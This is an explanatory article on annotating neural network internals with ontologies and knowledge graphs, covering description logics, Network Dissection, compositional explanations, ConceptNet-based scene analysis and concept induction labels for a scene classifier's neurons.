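# Annotating the internals of neural networks with ontologies and knowledge graphs

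## Ontologies, reasoners and the internal parts of a neural network

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "street", by computing thousands or billions of unnamed intermediate numbers. An ontology is a formal, machine-readable vocabulary that names the classes in a domain and states explicitly how they relate to one another. Several research groups have tried to attach concepts from an ontology to the internal parts of a trained network. They hope that a logic program can use these concepts to explain an output in words people already use, for example by reasoning that the photograph contains a crosswalk, that crosswalks are road markings, and so on up to "street".

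The work belongs to explainable AI, a field that aims to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Its logical tools come from the semantic web, a family of standards for publishing data so that programs can combine it and reason over it.

### Facts, classes and reasoners

The basic unit of data on the semantic web is the triple, which has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "image 7, contains, crosswalk 1". The RDF (Resource Description Framework) standard defines the format. A knowledge graph is a set of triples, often a very large one. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) describes one example, DBpedia, which holds facts that programs extract from the information boxes of Wikipedia articles.

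Triples record facts but leave the meaning of the words open. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) fills that gap, and its logic comes from a family called description logics. A description logic is a fragment of first-order logic, small enough that a program can always determine in finite time whether a conclusion follows. It has names for classes (Crosswalk), for relations (contains) and for individual things (image 7). From these an author can build class expressions. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, set out the grammar of ALC, a basic description logic that OWL extends. If C and D are classes and R is a relation, then these are classes too:

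- ¬C, everything that is not a C
- C ⊓ D, everything that is both a C and a D
- C ⊔ D, everything that is a C or a D
- ∃R.C, everything that stands in relation R to at least one C
- ∀R.C, everything that stands in relation R only to Cs

∃contains.Crosswalk is the class of things that contain a crosswalk. General statements about classes, called axioms, take the form C ⊑ D, which means that every C is a D. This subclass relation is called subsumption. The axioms make up the TBox. Facts about individual things are called assertions, and they make up the ABox.

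Here is a toy TBox for street scenes:

1. Crosswalk ⊑ RoadMarking (every crosswalk is a road marking)
2. Skyscraper ⊑ Building (every skyscraper is a building)
3. ∃contains.RoadMarking ⊑ RoadScene (whatever contains a road marking is a road scene)
4. RoadScene ⊓ ∃contains.Building ⊑ StreetScene (a road scene that contains a building is a street scene)
5. RoadScene ⊓ ∀contains.¬Vehicle ⊑ EmptyRoad (a road scene that contains no vehicle is an empty road)

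Suppose the ABox holds four assertions: image 7 contains c, c is a crosswalk, image 7 contains s, and s is a skyscraper. It doesn't state that image 7 is a street scene, but a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from axioms and assertions, can infer this. Since c is a crosswalk, by axiom 1 it is a road marking. Image 7 therefore contains a road marking, so by axiom 3 it is a road scene. Since s is a skyscraper, by axiom 2 it is a building. Image 7 is therefore a road scene that contains a building, so by axiom 4 it is a street scene. The four assertions and four axioms form a justification of this conclusion, meaning a minimal set of statements from which it follows.

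The axioms and assertions *entail* the conclusion, meaning that it is true in every possible situation in which all of them are true. They do not settle whether image 7 is an empty road. The ABox mentions no vehicle in the image, but every statement fits both a situation where the picture also contains a bus and one where it contains no vehicle. Under this open-world assumption, which people used to databases tend to find odd, what nobody has stated is unknown rather than false. To obtain EmptyRoad, someone would have to assert outright that nothing in image 7 is a vehicle.

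The open-world assumption suits image data because people who annotate images leave things out. In one experiment, Sarker and colleagues looked for a class expression that would separate pictures of markets from pictures of warehouses and workrooms, and their software returned "contains a sentient agent". One of the warehouse pictures showed a man driving a forklift, but the annotations did not list him. Another experiment produced "contains no floor" and "contains no ceiling" as descriptions of outdoor warehouses. Under the open-world assumption, neither description follows from a list of the objects in a picture, because an object missing from the list may still be in the scene.

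Reasoning in richer logics also takes more computation. Confalonieri and Guizzardi point to EL, a lightweight description logic that allows only "and" and ∃, as a common choice for biomedical ontologies because reasoning in it takes polynomial time. Axioms 1 to 4 above can be written in EL, but axiom 5 cannot, since it needs both ∀ and ¬.

### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers. In the simplest case a layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a table of learned weights W, adds learned offsets b, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function f:

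h′ = f(Wh + b)

Each position in the list h′ is a neuron, and the number it holds for a given input is its activation. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses an image classifier whose last hidden layer has 64 neurons, so that layer represents each photograph as 64 numbers.

Convolutional image networks contain filters, which are small sets of weights that the network applies at every position of an image. Each filter produces a map of activations. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, as Sawant and Krejčí explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). A component is any such part that can be labelled.

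A component need not be a single neuron. The 64 activations of a photograph are the coordinates of a point in a 64-dimensional space, and a researcher can pick any direction v in that space and measure how far the point lies along it:

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₆₄h₆₄

A neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Researchers look at other directions because neurons are often polysemantic, "activating for several unrelated types of feature" (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept is only rarely active (reviewed by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). The section on the limits of symbolic labels covers how far polysemantic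 neurons undermine single-neuron labels.

One can look for a meaningful component either by starting with a concept and finding where the network represents it, or by splitting the network into parts and then asking what each part does.

A probe is a small classifier for a concept chosen in advance. It estimates the probability that the concept is present from the activations h, in the simplest case as σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Someone has to supply inputs with and without the concept, and training then finds w and b without changing the original network. The learned w is a direction for the concept. A probe can only find concepts its designer thought to look for. It can also succeed on activations that play no part in producing the output, so Sharkey and colleagues want probes used only to generate hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis requires an intervention,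 which means changing the activation, or the concept in the input, and checking whether the output changes.

A sparse autoencoder starts with the splitting. It is a second network, trained to reproduce the activations of one layer after passing them through a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + d

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and E, D, b and d are learned. In a common version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), so the autoencoder does well only if it rebuilds h from a few active entries of z. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), z may have tens of thousands or even millions of entries. Each entry is a feature, and a column of D gives its direction. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so the features have no names, and an ontology might be useful for naming them.

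Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced real activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The reconstructions leave out some information that the model uses, so even good labels on the features describe the activations incompletely.

### Component labels and input readings

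"Annotating a neuron with the class Crosswalk" can mean two things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

It can mean recording that the neuron stands for crosswalks. This is a component label, which could be written as the triple "neuron 1, stands for, Crosswalk". Dalal, Sarker and colleagues gave neuron 1 of their classifier this label. Combined with the toy ontology, the label is useful for cataloguing, because axiom 1 lets a query for all neurons whose labels fall under RoadMarking return neuron 1. But a reasoner cannot conclude anything about image 7 from it, because the label describes the network, not any photograph.

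Or it can mean treating the neuron's activation on image 7 as evidence that image 7 contains a crosswalk. This is an input reading, and it produces the assertion that image 7 belongs to ∃contains.Crosswalk. From this assertion and axioms 1 and 3, a reasoner can infer that the image belongs to RoadScene. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, produces annotations of this sort with mapping networks. These probes take a classifier's activations on a picture of a train and output whether the picture belongs to a given concept of an ontology.

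If a component label is turned into an input reading by a rule such as "if the neuron activates, assert the concept", the rule can assert concepts that are absent from the input. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often this happens. Neuron 22 of the scene classifier, labelled "skyscraper", activated on 99.4% of images of skyscrapers but also on 54.9% of images without one. Dalal and colleagues call the second figure the label's error margin and treat it as the chance that a detection is wrong.

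That reading is mistaken, because the chance that an activation indicates a skyscraper also depends on how common skyscrapers are. If 100 of 1,000 photographs showed a skyscraper, neuron 22 would activate on about 99 of those 100 and about 494 of the other 900, so roughly five activations in six would be false alarms. When Dalal and colleagues counted only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum, the false alarms fell to about 1% of images without a skyscraper. But a higher threshold may also miss more real skyscrapers, so anyone who wants to interpret activations this way has to measure both rates at their chosen threshold.

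An ordinary OWL reasoner treats every fact it is given as certain. If image 7 has a correct label for a crosswalk and a wrong one for a skyscraper, the reasoner will still produce a valid proof that the image is a street scene.

Another difficulty is that an axiom like number 5 requires a negative assertion. A probe's output is yes or no, so a "no" can serve as that assertion. An inactive neuron does not provide one unless a researcher decides, and checks, that inactivity means the concept is absent.

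### From input-output behaviour to internal parts

In a 2017 paper, Sarker and colleagues first proposed using OWL and large public ontologies to explain trained networks. Earlier researchers had extracted if-then rules from networks, but the rule sets tended to be long and hard to read. Background knowledge can shorten them. For example, if a network gives the same output for "oak and q" as for "maple and q", and an ontology lists oaks and maples as trees, one rule about trees replaces the separate rules for oaks and maples.

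Their experiments were tiny. The main one used six photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes: three outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three indoor ones as negative. They did not run a network, but used the dataset's own scene categories in place of a classifier's output. They linked the objects listed for each photograph to SUMO, a general-purpose ontology of about 25,000 terms. They then ran DL-Learner, a program for concept induction, the search for a class expression that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Its ten answers included "contains a window" and "contains a transitway", a SUMO class that appears nowhere in the annotations.

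In another run, the explanation "contains no furniture" failed to separate warehouses from workrooms because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. This weakness is inherent in the method, since its explanations depend on how the ontology's designers defined their categories, regardless of what the network does. Sarker and colleagues studied only input-output behaviour, but they already planned to apply the approach to sets of hidden neurons.

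*On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI*, Lecue's 2020 survey in the journal *Semantic Web*, made the broader case for knowledge graphs. Lecue objected that existing explanations of neural networks offered correlations at best. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to an output, has no meaning until a person interprets it. Lecue suggested that knowledge graphs could supply the missing semantics because they encode context and relations and support inference. Lecue also listed the meaning of a group of hidden units among the open questions.

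Research soon turned to the network's internal parts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite published their mapping networks in 2021. Two years later Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, including two of the 2017 authors, labelled individual neurons with classes from a hierarchy derived from Wikipedia, and contrasted this with the earlier focus on input-output behaviour. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, applied the method to crop classifiers, using measured image properties in place of object names. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) takes the opposite approach and builds a graph from a model's own features.

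Evidence that ontologies help the people who read the explanations has grown more slowly. In *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, Maddalena, Baião and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on ontologies in explainable AI, 17 of which addressed how ontologies affect the expressiveness of explanations or users' understanding of them. They saw potential for ontologies to improve both but found little empirical testing.

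## Matching neurons to logical combinations of labelled concepts

Computer-vision researchers labelled the filters of image networks with plain words several years before anyone labelled them with ontology classes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared where in an image a filter responds with where people had marked an object. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) call this arguably the most prominent approach of its kind in their survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. In 2020 Mu and Andreas replaced the single words with formulas that combine words using "and", "or" and "not". Both methods were tried on small convolutional networks and are no longer current, but later attempts to use ontologies and knowledge graphs started from them.

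### Network Dissection

The method needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five annotated collections into one, called Broden, with nearly 1,200 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of its images carry labels pixel by pixel, and one pixel can be "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. The pixels that carry a given label form that concept's mask. To label one filter (the papers also say "unit" or "neuron"), the procedure runs as follows:

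1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the filter's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the filter's mask, M.
4. For each concept, with mask L, add up over the images the pixels in both masks and divide by the pixels in at least one of them. This is the intersection over union, |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
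5. Label the filter with the highest-scoring concept, provided its score is above 0.04.

A six-pixel example from La Rosa and Gilpin's *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) shows the arithmetic. A 1 means that the filter is active at that pixel or, for a label, that the pixel carries it.

| | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
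| Concept A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Concept B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Concept C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

The filter and concept B share pixels 1 and 2 and together cover pixels 1 to 4, so B scores 2/4 = 0.5. Concept A also shares two pixels with the filter but covers two others where the filter is inactive, so it scores 2/5 = 0.4. Network Dissection would label this filter with concept B.

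A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low next to these figures, and step 2 is part of the reason. If a filter's mask holds 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the filter never fires outside the concept. Large concepts such as sky or wall therefore can't score well, even if a filter follows them closely.

Intersection over union penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow, which matters a great deal when the concepts come from a hierarchy. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that activates on pets, and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of activating pictures that show the concept is as high for "animal" as for "pet", and the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron is as high for "dog" as for "pet". Intersection over union gives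 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and intersection over union was one of only five whose scores reliably dropped when they made a correct label too narrow or too broad.

Bau and colleagues also had people evaluate the labels. Raters looked at the patches that most strongly activated each filter of AlexNet, an early image network, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, since Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there. These percentages cover only filters whose descriptions people could agree on (194 of 256 in the last layer), so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

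Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single filters. They replaced the 256 filters of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network's classifications stayed the same. But the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one component fell by 80%. If concepts lay along most directions in the activation space, the rotation should have made little difference. At least in this network, individual filters were better places to look for nameable concepts than arbitrary directions.

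### Formulas in place of single words

A filter may respond to something for which Broden has no single word. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the score but allowed the label to be a logical formula. A formula's mask is easy to compute from the masks of its concepts. "A or B" covers the pixels in either mask, "A and B" the pixels in both, and "not A" the pixels outside A's mask. In the six-pixel example, "A and B" covers only pixels 1 and 2, both of which activate the filter, so it scores 2/3, higher than any single concept.

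The number of possible formulas is enormous, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. Their program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every connective and every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

They applied it to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 concepts. The average score rose by 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some gain was inevitable, because the search keeps the highest-scoring formula and single concepts are among the candidates. Individual examples are better evidence of improvement. Network Dissection labels filter 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05, while the ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football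 fields, and scores 0.17. Longer formulas also reduce repetition. "Pool table" was the best single-concept label for 15 filters, but 97% of the labels were unique with three-concept formulas.

Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen filters. They judged that 69% joined concepts meaningfully and that the other 31% were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful filters included 50 whose concepts were related in meaning, such as kinds of tower, and 10 that narrowed a concept, as in "(water or river) and not blue". The other 28 are harder to classify. One had the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape". The pictures show that all three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A formula that joins unrelated words may therefore indicate either a polysemantic filter or a gap in the vocabulary, and the score does not show which.

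Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to find ways to fool the network. One filter that contributed to the prediction "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When they coloured the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", both in this network and in several others. Another filter responded to ice and igloos and contributed to "clean room". Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied. These interventions on the input support the formulas better than overlap does, but the cases are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

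A neuron with a high score can still be relying on a crude shortcut. Mu and Andreas ran the same search on a text model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the model towards "contradiction". In the image network, predictions tended to be more accurate when well-explained filters were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the text model, predictions tended to be less accurate when well-explained neurons were active (−0.60), because the neurons that short formulas described best were the ones relying on crude shortcuts.

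### Logical form without axioms

The formula "(Water or river) and not blue" could be written in description logic notation as (Water ⊔ River) ⊓ ¬Blue, but in Network Dissection and in Mu and Andreas's method, each concept is only a set of pixels and no axioms connect the concepts. If an ontology contained the axiom River ⊑ Water, a reasoner could shorten the formula to Water ⊓ ¬Blue, and a query for filters that respond to bodies of water could find it. Without the axiom, nothing follows from the formula beyond what propositional logic allows for any three unrelated symbols. The formulas also contain no relations, so they cannot express "contains a crosswalk" or "above". "Not blue" means that the pixel lacks the label "blue", whereas under OWL's open-world assumption a missing label would leave the colour unknown.

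With a class hierarchy, Mu and Andreas might have had fewer formulas to read by hand. A program could check whether the concepts in a formula share a close superclass, and flag the formula as polysemantic if they don't. It would handle the towers correctly but would wrongly flag the vertical rails, because cradles and buses are alike in shape and ordinary hierarchies don't group things by shape.

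Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a hierarchy for a different purpose. They linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a lexical database that arranges English nouns by the "is a" relation. Since cats and dogs are animals, every pixel in the "cat" or "dog" mask also belongs in the "animal" mask. Taking unions of masks in this way turned 672 labelled objects into 1,177 concepts without new annotation. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched some filter by intersection over union were added by this step. The method infers new facts about pixels from subclass statements, but it makes no other kind of inference.

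Once the hierarchy is included, the choice of score can change which concept ranks first. For one ResNet-18 filter, intersection over union ranked "house" first, at 0.098, compared with 0.031 for its superclass "building". Massidda and Bacciu also tried the share of a concept's pixels on which the filter is active, which ranked "bandstand" first and "pavilion" second. They prefer this score for polysemantic filters because it does not penalise a filter for responding to other things too. But "dog" ties with "pet" on this score in the example above, so its tendency to favour narrow classes may come from how it is calculated as much as from the filter.

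### Scenes and their core concepts in ConceptNet

The filter labels so far describe what a filter responds to, but they do not explain why the network mistook a particular bedroom for a utility room. In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tried to explain such mistakes with ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday facts about common words. Lécué had argued for this use of knowledge graphs in the 2020 survey described earlier.

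Guan and colleagues define two lists of core concepts for each scene. For a bedroom, these concepts might be bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp. The broad list contains every concept that ConceptNet relates to the scene and that also appears in the annotations of the scene's images. The narrow list keeps those that occur in at least a minimum share of the scene's images. Guan and colleagues set this minimum as high as possible while still giving every scene a different list. The narrow list also includes the scene's two most frequent concepts, even if ConceptNet does not mention them.

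They then run a version of Network Dissection on one image at a time, which yields the set of concepts that the filters pick out in that image. Three numbers compare this set with a scene's core concepts. Suppose the filters pick out floor, wall, armchair, lamp and book in a picture of a bedroom:

- consistency is the share of core concepts found, here 4/7
- similarity is the intersection over union of the two sets, here 4/8
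- difference is the number of extra concepts divided by the number of core concepts, here 1/7

If the network misclassifies an image, the concepts found should fit the wrongly predicted scene better than the true one. With the broad list, they did so on the consistency measure for 78.5% of the misclassified images in ADE20K. The figure fell to 43.0% when Guan and colleagues instead used a scene's top ten concepts from the data set, so ConceptNet seems to help, but with the narrow list it was only 51.4%. The narrow list did better for correct predictions. The filters detected on average 53.7% of the core concepts in correctly classified images and 47.3% in misclassified images of the same scenes. This gap of about six points is too small to explain an individual prediction with much confidence, and needing different lists for mistakes and correct predictions is a drawback.

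The framework also uses ConceptNet to merge concepts that mean nearly the same thing, such as "armchair" and "chair". It converts the graph into vectors, placing related concepts close together, and groups neighbours into clusters. With 168 clusters, the overlap between filters and concepts was 26.3% higher than with the unmerged vocabulary. This is similar to joining the concepts in each cluster with "or", except that closeness in the graph determines which concepts are joined.

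Guan and colleagues also tested whether the core concepts help identify the filters that matter. They gave each filter a score that rises with every core concept it detects and falls with every other concept. Setting high-scoring filters to zero lowered accuracy, and setting low-scoring ones to zero raised it by about 1.3%. Because this test changes the network itself, it is the most convincing of their results, though a modest one.

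Their main result is much larger but much harder to interpret. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the three measures together with the network's hidden activations. Accuracy rose from 52.96% to 67.11% on ADE20K and from 29.26% to 32.27% on a second data set, OpenSurfaces. But the measures depend on which concepts the filters respond to, and the method identifies those concepts by comparing activations with human-drawn masks of the same image. As defined, the new classifier therefore has indirect access to a list of the objects in the picture, which the original network never had. Guan and colleagues report no support vector machine trained on the activations alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from ConceptNet.

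The framework uses the knowledge graph ConceptNet as a list of related words and a measure of closeness, but it contains no reasoner. It links "no bed found" to "not a bedroom" by comparing set sizes, without any axiom stating that bedrooms contain beds.

### Changes to the search and the masks since 2023

Mu and Andreas's image formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a filter's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each, so one filter can have different labels at different activation strengths.

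The 2025 work on optimal search addressed the risk that beam search misses the best formula. In the six-pixel example, the best formula of up to three concepts is "(C and not A) or B", which scores 3/4. Its first part, "C and not A", scores only 1/3, so a search that kept just the two best formulas at each length would discard it and never reach the answer. La Rosa and Gilpin calculate the highest score that any extension of each partial formula could reach, so they can safely discard a partial formula when another formula is certain to score higher. On Broden, their search took about 96 minutes per filter, roughly as long as the original beam search, and it is guaranteed to find the best formula within the length limit.

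In a comparison of the two searches, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of filters in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, another image network. The best formulas scored only slightly higher. In ResNet-18, the average score for the affected filters rose from 0.073 to 0.077. But in about three-quarters or more of these cases, the best formula used different concepts. Formulas with nearly the same score can thus describe a filter quite differently, which is a problem for anyone who wants to store one of them as the filter's meaning.

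Sometimes two formulas have exactly the same score. Beam search described one filter as "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The first formula suggests that the filter responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but no image in the data set shows a ball pit in a dining room, so that exception was untested. If an ontology stated that nothing is both a ball pit and part of a dining room, a reasoner could prove the two formulas equivalent. Without such an axiom, they differ in meaning, and the data set provides no evidence for choosing between them.

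The labels can also change with the sample of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a check that repeats the labelling on 100 random resamples of the images and uses a cut-off of 95 to decide which labels to report. Network Dissection's labels were less varied than those of CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to words with a vision-language model, possibly because Network Dissection also considers a concept's location.

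The most practical obstacle was that people had to draw the masks by hand. Dalal and colleagues note in their paper on crop classifiers that agricultural image collections generally have no masks. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use a segmentation model to generate masks for any list of words the user supplies. For a scene classifier, the resulting formulas scored about as well as those from human masks. The gain was clearer for a classifier of bird species, whose images had no suitable masks. Probing it with the annotated scenes of ADE20K produced labels such as "pool table". In a study with 100 participants, the ADE20K labels were rated 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for labels from machine-generated masks of the bird images.

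Machine-drawn masks introduce mistakes, such as tanks labelled as arcade machines. For the strongest activations of the scene classifier, only 56% of the labels matched those from human masks. Many of the mismatched labels differed in wording or detail, such as "CD player" and "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin tried to reconcile them by moving up WordNet to a shared superclass, but this worked for only 4% of the concepts, and WordNet had no suitable superclass even for "cushion" and "pillow".

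## Labelling a scene classifier's neurons with a Wikipedia class hierarchy

Researchers at Kansas State University developed a system that labels neurons without the masks that Network Dissection and the methods based on it require. It needs only a list of the objects in each image, and it searches for each neuron's label in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the system, drawing on papers that go back to 2023.

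### Concept induction and coverage

Concept induction takes three inputs: a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and a knowledge base K that mentions every example as an individual. It searches for a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the first condition requires K to prove that every positive example is a member of E. The second condition requires only that K does not prove that any negative example is a member of E, so K need not rule out its membership. An image without a crosswalk tag therefore meets this condition for "contains a crosswalk" even if the annotator overlooked a crosswalk. In practice, concept induction treats a missing tag as a missing object, although OWL's open-world assumption leaves open whether the object is present.

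Often no expression separates the two sets perfectly, and the program returns a ranked list of approximations. The Kansas State researchers rank them by coverage, the share of examples that E puts on the correct side:

coverage(E) = (|{p ∈ P : K ⊨ E(p)}| + |{n ∈ N : K ⊭ E(n)}|) / |P ∪ N|

Suppose there are 10 positive and 90 negative images, and E fits 8 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. Its coverage is (8 + 85)/100 = 0.93. An expression that fits no image scores (0 + 90)/100 = 0.90, which is nearly as high. When N is much larger than P, almost any expression that rarely applies gets a high score.

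DL-Learner, the program behind the warehouse experiments, starts from broad expressions and refines them, testing each candidate against the examples. This was too slow for labelling neurons. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) note that one run can easily take over two hours and that such a project may need thousands of runs. They switched to ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), a heuristic program that two of them had developed and that runs ten to a hundred times faster. DL-Learner can handle elaborate OWL axioms, but with ECII the researchers used a simpler knowledge base, which holds only subclass statements of the form C ⊑ D and the facts about which image contains what.

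### Neuron 1, from hypothesis to test

Dalal and colleagues trained a ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, on 6,187 photographs from ADE20K to classify images into ten scene types: kitchen, bathroom, bedroom, living room, dining room, conference room, street, highway, skyscraper and building facade. It was right on 86.5% of the validation images, while the five other networks they tried all scored below 54%.

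They then passed 1,370 images through the network and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. Fourteen neurons never activated. For each of the other 50, P is the set of images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and N is the set that activate it to 20% or less. The researchers call these cut-offs their best guess, and their first version used others, such as 50% of the maximum.

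The system connects the images to the hierarchy by matching each object tag to the class with exactly the same name, so the tag "door" matches the class Door. It does not use ADE20K's outlines or scene labels. The classifier never receives the tags.

Dalal and colleagues describe neuron 1 in the most detail in their paper on structured background knowledge. Its maximum activation is 10.90, so P contains the images that activate it at 8.72 or above and N those at 2.18 or below. ECII's best expression was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994, although some of the images in P don't appear to show a crosswalk. The third-best was "bushes, bush", at 0.993.

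The label is only a hypothesis at this stage, so the researchers tested it on new images. They searched Google Images for "cross_walk", collected 233 results and passed 186 of them through the network. Neuron 1 was activated by 165 of these target images (88.7%) and by 28.9% of the images found by searching for the other neurons' labels. The researchers count a label as confirmed if more than 80% of its target images activate the neuron, regardless of how often other images do, so they confirmed "cross_walk".

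A confirmed label means that the neuron responded, possibly only faintly, to more than four in five images of the concept. The 2023 paper describes a stricter test, in which an image had to reach 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. That can't be right, because in a follow-up test where 91% of crosswalk images supposedly reached 8.72, the median activation was 4.13. The group's later tables give matching rates for several neurons under the heading "above zero".

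Even so, Dalal and colleagues could confirm only 20 of the 50 labels. They had intended to reject labels with low coverage, but coverage was at least 0.961 for every active neuron. It averaged 0.993 for the confirmed labels and 0.992 for the others, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Neuron 60 was labelled "paper_towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 pictures that Google returned for that label activated the neuron. The imbalance between P and N probably explains why unconfirmed labels scored so high. Few images drive a neuron close to its maximum, and nearly all the negative images lack a given pair of uncommon objects, which is enough for a near-perfect score.

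The search engine may have caused some of the failures. In the first version of the work, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a wristwatch of that name. Neuron 62's top label, "sideboard", failed, with only 21.0% of target images activating the neuron, while "buffet", another of its three best labels, passed with 83.6%. The two words can mean much the same piece of furniture, but a search for "buffet" presumably also returns tables laid with food, which may be closer to what a neuron in a classifier of dining rooms responds to.

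The researchers tested the confirmed labels on the fifth of the Google images they had kept back. They used a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Neuron 1 had a median activation of 4.13 on the 47 held-back crosswalk images and 0.00 on the others, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001). All 20 neurons passed except neuron 0, "building" (p = 0.0995). But passing shows only that a neuron responds more strongly to its own concept than to a mixture of other images. Neuron 43, "central_reservation" (the strip that divides a highway), passed easily even though 85.4% of the other images activated it.

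The procedure also works on other data. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated it with a different network and SUN2012, another collection of scenes, in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which also passed the Mann–Whitney test. One neuron was again labelled "crosswalk", and 81.3% of target images and 23.4% of other images activated it.

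### From an activation back to the image

Dalal and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to "read off" from the activations what a network has detected. The 88.7% for neuron 1 doesn't measure how reliable such a reading would be, because the chance that an activation is correct also depends on how common the concept is, as with the skyscraper neuron described earlier.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a crosswalk. Neuron 1 will activate on about 89 of those and about 260 of the other 900, so only 25% of its activations come from photographs with a crosswalk. If 100 of the photographs show a building, neuron 0 activates on 89 of those and 651 of the others, so 12% of its activations come from photographs with a building, compared with 10% of all the photographs.

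| Neuron and label | Target images that activate it | Other images that activate it | Chance that an activation is correct, if 10% of images show the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, open fireplace and coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 38% |
| 1, crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 25% |
| 0, building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 12% |
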